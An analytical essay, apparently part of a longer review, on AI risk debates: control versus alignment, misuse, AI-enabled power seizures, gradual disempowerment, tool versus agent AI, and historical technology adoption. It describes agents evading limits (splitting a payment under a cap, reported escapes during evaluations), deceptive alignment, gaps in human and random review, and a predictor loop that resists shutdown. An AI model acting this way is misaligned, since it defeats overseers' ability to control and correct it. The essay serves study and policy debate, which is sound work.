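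Narayanan and Kapoor describe the route to disaster in two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful AI safe through alignment, which means training a system to want what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful. They point out that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

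Such a limit would have constrained the agent that split an invoice into three payments of £8,000. If the bank itself had refused to send any supplier more than £10,000 in a week, the second payment would have failed, however clever the agent was.

The agent might still persuade a bank employee to lift the cap, or find a flaw in the bank's software. Scott Alexander raises this possibility on a larger scale in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to the essay from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and transforms the world within years. Alexander argues that AI companies with a superintelligent system could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. External limits can fail if the people or machines that maintain them fail, so the case for relying on those limits depends heavily on the prediction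 about persuasion.

### Control without alignment

Alignment changes the AI system itself, while control restricts it from outside. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that control without alignment is possible and doesn't seem particularly hard.

The measures they propose come mostly from computer security and accident prevention. Engineers can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, audit it, make its actions reversible and install automatic stops. They don't want to require a person to approve every action, because they think the person would either approve actions without checking them or slow the product so much that a less safe competitor wins.

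They have two main reasons for confidence. One is that organisations try out a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would then shut it down and redesign it. It would therefore never get the chance to turn the world into paperclips, as the AI does in a well-known thought experiment about taking a goal literally.

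The other is that poor control is bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies are a small sample, and a crash is unusually easy to blame on the manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that with social media, by contrast, harms were hard to trace to recommendation algorithms, market forces were arguably too weak and regulators acted slowly. The business argument is also weaker for a developer who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will win everything, because that developer might tolerate errors that would ruin a self-driving car company.

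Trial on minor tasks can also mislead, because a system pursuing more access would have a reason to behave well until it got it, as the example of the agent and the off-switch showed. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to help detect deception, and that further defences protect anything the model might damage. This answer is reasonable if detection improves about as fast as deception does, which they give grounds to hope for but don't establish.

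Alexander accepts that control is valuable early on, when AI is about as capable as people, because it gives them time to find something better. He grants that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed unintelligent and unagentic. He doubts it would work on anything stronger, and borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens to explain why. The joke is that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Alexander adds that intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry that their own employees might be spies. He thinks loyalty has to be part of the defence against an enemy that capable.

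The analogy is a good argument for working on alignment but a weaker one for giving up on control. Agencies vet their staff and also restrict what each employee can see, because vetting sometimes fails. The analogy also assumes an adversary with the resources of a state. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent AI from acquiring that kind of power, so the analogy won't persuade them unless they already doubt this.

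They chose not to answer Alexander point by point, saying that he mostly talks past them and misidentifies the points on which their view depends. His argument centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. They hardly discuss it because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems. They also object to how he treats forecasting. He argues that evolution had no reason to make people perfect forecasters, but they had already rejected a biological account of human ability and attributed it to people's mastery of tools.

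The complaint about forecasting seems fair. But his doubts about control don't depend on recursive self-improvement, since they would apply to any highly capable system, however slowly people built it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. Their thesis therefore depends more on whether it happens than their main text suggests.

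Another disagreement is about how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. They think nuclear war is different, because its probability mostly reflects how an unknowable future will unfold.

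Alexander replies that forecasters are deeply uncertain about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He also recalls people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. He is right that calling a risk speculative doesn't make it smaller, and a 2% chance of an asteroid impact would justify some preparation. But he admits that he is only inferring that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to neglect such risks. For catastrophic risks, they recommend building resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks, and doing research to reduce the uncertainty.

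### What changed in 2026

On 14 September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got past their restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published a reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It still favors control, arguing that extra investment there is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. But it no longer presents control as easy, describing it instead as an unsolved problem that will need adequate investment as agents improve. It also concedes that the original essay was too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

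It also concedes that the original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This affects the theory because Narayanan and Kapoor held in 2025 that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, and they relied on early, low-stakes use to expose bad systems. An agent that does damage during testing does so before any customer, auditor or regulator has decided whether to trust it.

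People still made the decisions in such a case, since someone at the company built the test and chose the restrictions. The claim that human use decides the outcome still holds, but the humans are now a few engineers and managers. Much of the original thesis's appeal was that many separate people and institutions could say no.

### What the two camps agree on

The two camps had already published a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The statement lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply.

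| Question | What both camps accept | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI a normal technology? | Yes, before strong AGI; no, if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade | The *AI 2027* side gives median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI; Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Has anyone solved alignment? | No, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other means of control will still work once AI is superhuman |
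| Should AI run critical systems? | Current AI should not | The *AI 2027* side might hand over some important decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Could AI rapidly improve AI? | If it did so in secret, that would be dangerous | Whether a lack of real-world data and other bottlenecks would slow it down |

The statement clarifies where the two camps disagree more than it settles anything about the distant future. Both think human choices largely determine what weaker AI does, and both think this could stop being true. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their framework would have failed or lost its usefulness. Their thesis therefore allows for continued progress, but not for strong AGI that soon. They don't expect it by then because they think it will require slow feedback from the real world as well as laboratory work. The *AI 2027* side expects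 AI progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research.

One of the agreed points already looks doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues expected AI before strong AGI to function mostly as a tool and to be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. Less than a year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Mostly a tool" describes those agents poorly, even if they weren't strong AGI.

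The agreement on alignment is more useful in practice, because if people should treat every system as possibly misaligned, both camps have reason to restrict what AI can access, whichever is right about superintelligence.

### Misuse: one bad choice among many

Alignment and control are meant to keep AI from acting against the people responsible for it. Neither helps much when those people want to do harm, as *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* acknowledges. In such cases human use determines what the AI does, and the result can still be catastrophic.

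In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examined three ways AI might contribute to human extinction: by helping to bring about a nuclear war, by creating and releasing pathogens, and by deliberately altering the climate. According to The Sociable, they concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

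Human extinction would be difficult to cause, largely because so many people live in so many places. An attack that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave about eight million alive. Michael Vermeer, the RAND study's first author, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. But extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and scenarios like RAND's can show what a catastrophe would require but not how likely it is.

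Every condition The Sociable lists is something people do. Someone sets the harmful aim, and someone provides the access and authority. If these are different people, those who control access can stop the attack, but if they are the same, the attacker decides whether to hold back.

Even if almost everybody chooses well, a catastrophe can become likely when many people have the means to cause one. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten thousand people could build a dangerous pathogen, and that each has a one in ten million chance of releasing one. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.1%. If AI gave the same ability to ten million people with the same inclinations, the chance would rise to about 63%.

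Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences against misuse outside the model, at the later steps needed to cause harm. They argue that a model often can't recognise misuse because the harm depends on context. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they think email filters and secure browsers do more good than a model that refuses to write the email. For biological weapons, they would tighten controls on dangerous materials and equipment. They consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already widely available online.

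Two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), dispute the reassuring part of this. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. A single success is weak evidence of how many others tried and failed, and chemistry isn't virology. But if tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than experts assumed, a system that can guide an amateur through difficulties helps more than a search engine does. Controls on materials would then matter even more, since they work whatever the attacker has learned.

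### A small group that no longer needs other people

A group that uses AI to seize power may not want to harm anyone in particular, and its AI may follow every instruction. The danger is that the AI replaces the soldiers, officials and technicians whom would-be dictators have always needed, and who might refuse an order or warn the public.

A plot that needs a thousand people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it, has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI could do the work of all but twenty of them, the chance would be 82%. Real conspirators aren't independent, because they choose loyal partners and many stay quiet for fear of punishment. Even so, replacing people with AI reduces the number who could refuse to take part.

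Such a seizure might begin with a group inside a company that develops advanced AI or a government that has privileged access to it. The group would secretly use the best systems for planning, surveillance or cyberattacks. It would then put AI into jobs where a person might have objected, until the group controlled enough of the armed forces, the administration and communications that nobody could remove it. The group's rule would also have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. Past dictatorships have ended through mutinies, uprisings, foreign defeat and the deaths of rulers. AI could make mutinies and uprisings less likely, but its effect on the other two is harder to predict.

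The term "human use" is accurate in that the leaders could abandon the plot at any stage. But most people affected would have no such choice, and those who once had one would have lost it to a machine. The useful decisions come earlier, when a company or a state decides who may instruct its most capable systems and who can see those instructions. Kapoor and colleagues support this view by calling for whistleblower protections and warning against a secret burst of progress in AI.

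Perfect obedience makes this danger worse. Developers could train AI to refuse orders to overthrow a government, which would restore some of the check that soldiers now provide. But a group that controlled the developer might remove that training, and a system that decides for itself which orders are legitimate raises the same fears as independently acting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard concentrated power as a serious danger. They oppose policies that would limit powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because such policies create single points of failure. But they recognise that, if superintelligence is possible, wide access could lead to the release of a system that nobody can control. Misuse and seizures of power present a similar trade-off, since wide access increases the number of possible attackers and narrow access makes it easier for one group to gain an advantage over everyone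 else.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also explicitly excludes military AI, the most obvious means of seizing power, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. The AI Futures Project counts the military among the three users that matter most, along with governments and the AI companies themselves. It notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. The contracts don't show that anyone is planning a coup, but the argument that ordinary institutions will keep AI in check is incomplete if it leaves out the military, which has the weapons.

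### Handing over one function at a time

Gradual disempowerment, the slower path that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, can happen without a plot, and each decision to hand something over to AI can be reasonable in itself.

The firm with the payment agent might begin by letting it pay small invoices. The agent does this well, so the firm lets it choose suppliers, then negotiate contracts, and later decide which products to drop. Each step saves 1% of costs. The agent never exceeds its limits, because the firm keeps widening them. After several years the firm has no clerks left who know how to do the work, and its suppliers use agents designed to deal with other agents.

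A rival firm might decide to keep its staff. Suppose it sells each item for £100, spends £97 to make it and turns down four such savings of about £1 each. If competitors pass the savings on to their customers, the market price falls to about £96, and the rival loses about £1 on every sale. Its managers can still keep the staff, but the losses will gradually put the firm out of business.

A government could change the situation for all firms at once, for example by requiring them to keep people who can do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite good precedents in American meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies, which once competed at the expense of safety. They point out that such a race ends when regulation makes companies bear the costs. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that people have a lot of collective agency over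 how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy. The word "collective" matters because no single firm in the example has that agency.

Regulation becomes harder if governments go through the same process. A ministry might let AI draft its rules, then monitor compliance, then advise on whether the rules are working. Governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes and labour. If AI did most of the productive work, people would have less to withhold, even in a country that still held elections. This conjecture is partly about politics, and oil states offer mixed evidence for it. Some governments with large oil revenues need little tax from their citizens and are unresponsive to them, but Norway has oil revenues and a robust democracy.

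Narayanan and Kapoor say firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end. But this makes systems harder to understand and control, and they expect the resulting risks to discourage firms from giving up too much control. They also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

That limit works when a loss of control shows up as costly mistakes, but the firm in the example keeps promoting the agent because it makes few mistakes. The supervisory jobs may not help much either, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person who must approve everything tends to start approving without checking. They prefer auditing and monitoring, with people intervening where needed. This gives people control only if the auditors understand the work well enough to object and the firm could keep operating after they objected.

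"AI as Normal Technology" lists slow, cumulative harms such as inequality, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and the concentration of power among the systemic risks that become most important if AI is normal technology. It considers these risks unlikely to be existential, but says less about why. One reason for agreeing is that gradual change gives people time to notice and reverse it, as they did with child labour and leaded petrol. In those cases, though, people who wanted reform still had votes, jobs and expertise they could use to press for it. Gradual disempowerment would be dangerous to the extent that it took those away before enough people objected.

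## Theory: whether AI can be kept a tool

One way to avoid the dangers of goal-seeking systems is to build AI that gives people answers and leaves any action to them. Researchers have argued about this idea since at least 2012. Some doubt it would be as safe as it sounds, and others doubt that anyone would settle for it.

### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping AI a tool. The institute hoped to work out goals that would be safe to give a superintelligent agent. Karnofsky put the chance that this plan would end in disaster above 90%, even if 100 brilliant and experienced people had checked the safety argument, because nobody could test the plan before everything depended on it. He thought a tool would be safer and that the institute had overlooked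 this design.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then explains its result to the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick the driver, since nothing in it aims to make the driver take the route.

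He also answered three objections. A tool wouldn't need freedom to gather data, because it could recommend what to collect and let people decide. A tool that improved its own design could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce a better tool. And if some team built an agent anyway to gain power, it would probably ignore theories about safe goals too, so the remedy would be security measures against the team.

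Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year that "just show the user a plan" leaves out most of the work. A planner can't score every possible action on a hard problem, so it has to search selectively, and a person often can't check what it finds. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences, so the program must select what to show the user. If it selects explanations by how good the outcome will be, a false explanation may score higher than a true one.

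Suppose a payment tool rates possible reports to the clerk by how many invoices she will pay after reading them. A report that omits a supplier's history of fraud would rate highly. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* suggests avoiding this by finding the answer first and deciding separately how to present it. The tool would then rate plans by what they would achieve if the clerk adopted them, so misleading her into adopting a plan would not raise that plan's rating. This seems a good answer to the worry about deception, but it doesn't help when a plan's flaw is too subtle to show up in the summary or for the clerk to notice.

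Yudkowsky also denied that software is naturally a tool. A car's computer changes the fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, too fast for a person to approve each one. Many programs work this way, but people mostly notice the ones that need their approval.

Karnofsky later gave up part of his position. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, might make effective agents easier and faster to build than effective tools. He added that modern methods made it harder to see how a program reached its answer. He still saw some potential in tools. He had mostly changed his mind about whether people could build a powerful tool whose reasoning they could inspect, and much less about whether such a tool would be safe.

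### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished more types of AI, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. In the invoice example, the oracle tells the clerk which suppliers are owed money, the genie pays Tuesday's batch when she asks, and the sovereign runs the accounts department. Bostrom uses "tool" to mean a system that isn't designed to pursue goals. An oracle might be a tool, or it might be an agent that can act only by answering questions.

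Bostrom thought the oracle, the genie and the sovereign could eventually do much the same things, since people could use any of them to build or imitate the others. The choice between them is about control, and he thought ranking them by safety was harder than it looks. For example, a perfectly obedient oracle gives great power to whoever asks the questions.

He also doubted that a powerful tool would stay passive. Solving hard problems takes a powerful search, and a sufficiently sophisticated search might plan its own work. Its plan could begin with getting more computers and removing the people who might interrupt it. He argued that if agent-like behaviour may appear anyway, it would be better to design an agent openly, so that programmers can see what it is trying to do.

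For a catastrophe to follow, though, the software has to be able to carry out the plan. A search that can only return text might find the same plan, but it could only print it. Designers who take Bostrom's worry seriously can therefore deny the search control over its own computing resources and network connections.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a less exotic way for a tool to become an agent. A tool asked for the best plan will consider all the resources its owner has, including the AI itself. The best way to pay 400 invoices by Friday may well be to give the AI the bank login. The AI gets that access only if someone follows its advice, but the advice would often be good.

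### The cost of keeping a person involved

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that if the dangerous creativity Bostrom worried about appears only in very capable systems, developers who want such systems will have to allow it. He gave two reasons to expect agents to displace tools, and the first is economic.

Suppose an AI takes 2 seconds for each step of a 300-step job. A person needs 30 seconds to review a step, and the AI waits during each review.

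| Steps reviewed | AI's time | Person's time | Total | Chance that the person sees a single bad step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 0 | 10 minutes | 0% |
| One in ten, at random | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 10% |
| All | 10 minutes | 150 minutes | 160 minutes | 100% |

The job takes sixteen times as long with full review as with none. A faster model hardly helps, because even an infinitely fast one would save only ten of the 160 minutes. Gwern makes the same point about high-frequency trading. If a person causes half the delay in each decision, speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its overall speed.

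Reviewing one step in ten at random saves 135 minutes. If the AI makes 20 mistakes in the 300 steps, the reviewer has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one. Random checks are therefore a decent way to discover that a system is error-prone, but they will miss a single disastrous step nine times out of ten.

The firm could instead review the 30 riskiest steps, such as those that move money or delete records. The reviewer would catch a payment of £24,000 but might miss three payments of £8,000 unless they saw them together. This approach works only if someone knows in advance which kinds of step are risky. The figures also assume that the reviewer understands each step in 30 seconds and stays alert.

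In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI safety grantmaker Ajeya Cotra describes the same choice at the scale of AI research. Checking everything slows progress, but checking less may give AI systems the power to take over. She considers it crucial to find a setup that people can justifiably rely on. The delay depends on how often people check, however. Someone who spends half an hour each evening reviewing what a system did that day adds little delay, though by then its actions may be impossible to undo.

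Gwern argues that the person's contribution also shrinks as AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer proposed moves and the person picked among them. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing person made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. The example is good evidence that human skill can stop adding anything, but weaker evidence about jobs like the firm's, because the rules of chess define winning, while the firm has to decide what it wants to spend money on.

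### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and what to try next should beat one that learns from a fixed dataset. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional, and it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof relies on the fact that an agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except communicate.

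His idea of action is very broad, however. In many of his examples, a program chooses which part of an image to examine, or how large an adjustment to make during training. No person approves these choices, but they change nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo improved by making moves on a simulated board. A developer could use all of these methods and still require the clerk to approve every payment. The argument therefore shows that AI benefits from making choices, but not that it has to make them in the world.

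The argument has more force where a system can learn only from real consequences. According to Gwern, YouTube once replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would choose next with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system still only suggested videos, but it could change viewers' tastes.

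Gwern makes a similar argument about Google Maps. The routing program may have no aim, but the company presumably tests versions on drivers and keeps those that increase use. So many drivers also follow the directions that they change the traffic. The product as a whole may therefore push towards something its users didn't ask for, even though every driver can ignore the directions. This is a problem for Karnofsky, whose main example was Google Maps and who considered only the program.

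### Many services, or short horizons

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent. A firm could use separate services to read invoices, check suppliers and forecast cash flow, each with a limited task and limited resources. None of them would need a lasting aim for the firm. Bostrom had objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that the economy contains too many tasks, and that they change too fast, for anyone to write special software for each. Drexler answered that AI could also automate the development of new services.

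The main difficulty is coordination. A person or another service has to decide whether a supplier looks doubtful enough to postpone a payment when the cash forecast favours paying now. If a person decides, the delay from human involvement returns. If another service decides, the collection of services may behave like an agent, as Carlsmith noted of his own example of a chief executive's work. Drexler didn't claim to have removed the danger. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later statement that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

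In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman thought people would not lose a contest with AI agents that plan years ahead. Chance events make the distant future hard to predict, so extra computing power should help less with a ten-year strategy than with a chess move or a piece of code. People could let AI do the short-term work and set the strategy themselves, much as a chief executive relies on engineers who are better at engineering.

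But a long-range AI could use the same short-range systems as people. It might then win without special foresight if its judgement were about as good as a person's and it could work without sleep and run many copies of itself. Barak and Edelman's argument is also about whether people could keep up if they stayed in charge of strategy, not whether they would choose to stay in charge.

### What the products on sale suggest

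Companies now sell agents that do what Gwern expected. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read a program's files, change them, run tests and try again when the tests fail. Users can require approval for some of these actions or turn most approvals off. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the companies' interest in agents to customer demand.

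Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, which fitted the first popular chatbots, but only for a few years. Yudkowsky was right that developers wouldn't treat asking the user as the obvious design.

The origin of these agents fits Bostrom's story less well. Developers gave language models access to software and trained them to finish tasks, rather than discovering that a passive search had started acting on its own. GPT-3 provides some support for Bostrom, because it could imitate agents even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern says he had thought of agents arising inside tools as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 imitated them.

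The evidence on Gwern's claim about intelligence is mixed. Modern agents gain much of their ability from predicting a huge fixed collection of text, which is how he would train a tool, and then gain more from reinforcement learning. Drexler's forecast also looks half right. Agents call on many separate programs, but a single general model often writes code, reads contracts and plans trips. Nobody has run the kind of years-long contest that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

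Customers buy agents when nothing stops them, but this doesn't show that tools would have been inadequate. If reviewing every step made software sixteen times slower, most firms would choose to skip the review, but they might accept it for a chemical plant or a weapons system, where a government could also require it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for a powerful AI without agency, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero the same year to develop Scientist AI.

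Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree with three components: intelligence (knowledge and reasoning), affordances (the actions open to a system), and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. If losing control of an AI requires a good deal of all three components, removing any one should prevent most of the risk.

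Intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can affect the world) and goal-directedness are not equally easy to remove. Removing intelligence defeats the purpose, although a developer can limit a system's knowledge to one subject. Affordances are hard to eliminate from a useful system, since Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even one on an isolated computer can affect the people who read its answers. Scientist AI therefore depends mainly on removing goal-directedness.

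The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose the firm asks about a new supplier, and the evidence leaves a 95% chance that it is genuine and a 5% chance that it is a fraud. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would approve the payment. Scientist AI is supposed to consider both theories and report a 5% risk, which the firm might consider too high.

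Training would reward accurate explanation, with an objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the world. Its predictions could still be self-fulfilling. For instance, a forecast that a candidate will lose an election might discourage her supporters. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, but it also makes the predictions somewhat less useful. A central bank that plans to publish a forecast of a bank run needs to know what will happen after people read it.

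Bengio and colleagues also claim that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, whereas they think it tends to make present systems more prone to deception. They reason that the training problem has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. But the guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit, so a developer can infer little from it about the errors of a system trained with a realistic amount of computing power. Those errors might be largest in the unfamiliar situations where safety matters most.

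They foresee three uses: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and checking the actions of agents. The first use partly answers Gwern's point about learning. The system could work out which experiment would be most informative without being an agent, and people could run the experiment. The delay from relying on people would remain, but laboratory work is often slow anyway.

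As a check on agents, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. This could make it practical to review every step, because a machine would replace the person who takes 30 seconds on each one. The limit would have to be set carefully. If it were one in 10,000 and an agent took 1,000 actions a day, all just under the limit, the chance of serious harm each day would be nearly 10%. Like a human reviewer, the checker would also have to judge related payments together. It would not help if a developer left it out to save money.

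### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed a similar rule in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would let developers build systems that are strong in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not in all three. To enforce this, he favours limits on computing power and strict legal liability for developers who try to combine all three.

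The rule would require people to give up much less than a ban on advanced AI would. It would allow a self-driving car, which may be highly autonomous but only drives. It would also allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which may beat every human expert but runs only when someone supplies a protein. A chatbot would be allowed too, since it can be both general and intelligent while responding only to requests.

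This approach also has an advantage over rules about a system's goals, because goals are hard to observe, while a regulator can check whether a product works on its own for a week. The regulator would still have to decide how much of each property counts as high, and companies would have good reason to stay just below that threshold. Current agents already have all three properties to some extent.

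The properties also differ in how hard they are to add. Making a driving system able to practise law as well would take years of research, if it is possible at all. Making a general and intelligent chatbot autonomous may take only a short program. A rule based on a model's properties at release would therefore not cover the easiest way to turn a tool into an independently acting system.

### A predictor in a loop

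Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result.

Suppose the firm writes a program that queries the predictor for the action that would lead to the most paid invoices by Friday. The program performs that action, enters the result and repeats the query. The predictor still only estimates probabilities and has no goal of its own. But the program and the predictor together count as an agent, since no person decides on each action. If disabling the off-switch would get more invoices paid, an accurate predictor will rank that action above leaving the switch alone, so the firm's query can lead the system to resist shutdown.

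Building the agent from an honest predictor would still help. Before each action, the firm could ask the predictor whether the action would stop the clerk from switching the system off, and the predictor would have no reason to lie, whereas an agent that had learned from rewards might. But the firm has to think to ask, and it has to act on the answer even when that costs it payments.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the loop under misuse, with examples such as asking how to build a new weapon. A firm that wanted its invoices paid might also build the loop through carelessness. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this with technical checks, security around the system and law. These measures are easiest to apply while one organisation runs the predictor on its own computers and can see what people ask. If anyone could download the predictor, the developer would no longer know who had connected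 it to something like a bank account.

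## Historical studies: what past technology adoption shows

A firm could connect a predictor to its bank account in an afternoon, but firms have usually taken much longer to reorganise their work around a new technology. Economists and historians have measured these delays, and Narayanan and Kapoor use their findings to predict that AI's large effects will take decades. People who expect agents to be different doubt that the findings apply to them.

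### Why electric motors took decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan lists separate delays for each of the four stages that lead from a new method to its social effects. Each stage also needs its own kind of evidence: benchmarks for methods, trials with users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for adaptation. A model that passes the bar exam has cleared only the first stage because, as Narayanan notes, answering exam questions is not what lawyers do all day.

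People can also be slow to adopt a finished product. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their first release. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The supplier ended the delay by making the choice for its users, which no electricity company could have done for a factory.

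The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881 (History News Network). David (1990) found that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share of that power took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts it at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

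The buildings caused much of the delay. A steam-powered factory had several floors stacked around one large engine, which drove every machine at the same speed through belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large motor gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, but this often required a new building. Many owners reasonably waited until the old building wore out.

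Unlike a motor, an agent might shorten this kind of delay by doing some of the reorganising itself. AI Futures Project argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to people, that fitting it into existing work is nearly trivial, much as a lawyer can start consulting a paralegal without redesigning the law firm. That is plausible for office work, but the firm would still have to decide what to give up, and its auditors and customers would have to accept the result.

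In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, using data from 1820 to 2003. Records of first use are often missing, so they used the shape of each technology's later growth in a country to infer when adoption began there. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they started using new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues report large differences in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, which they link partly to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage AI use.

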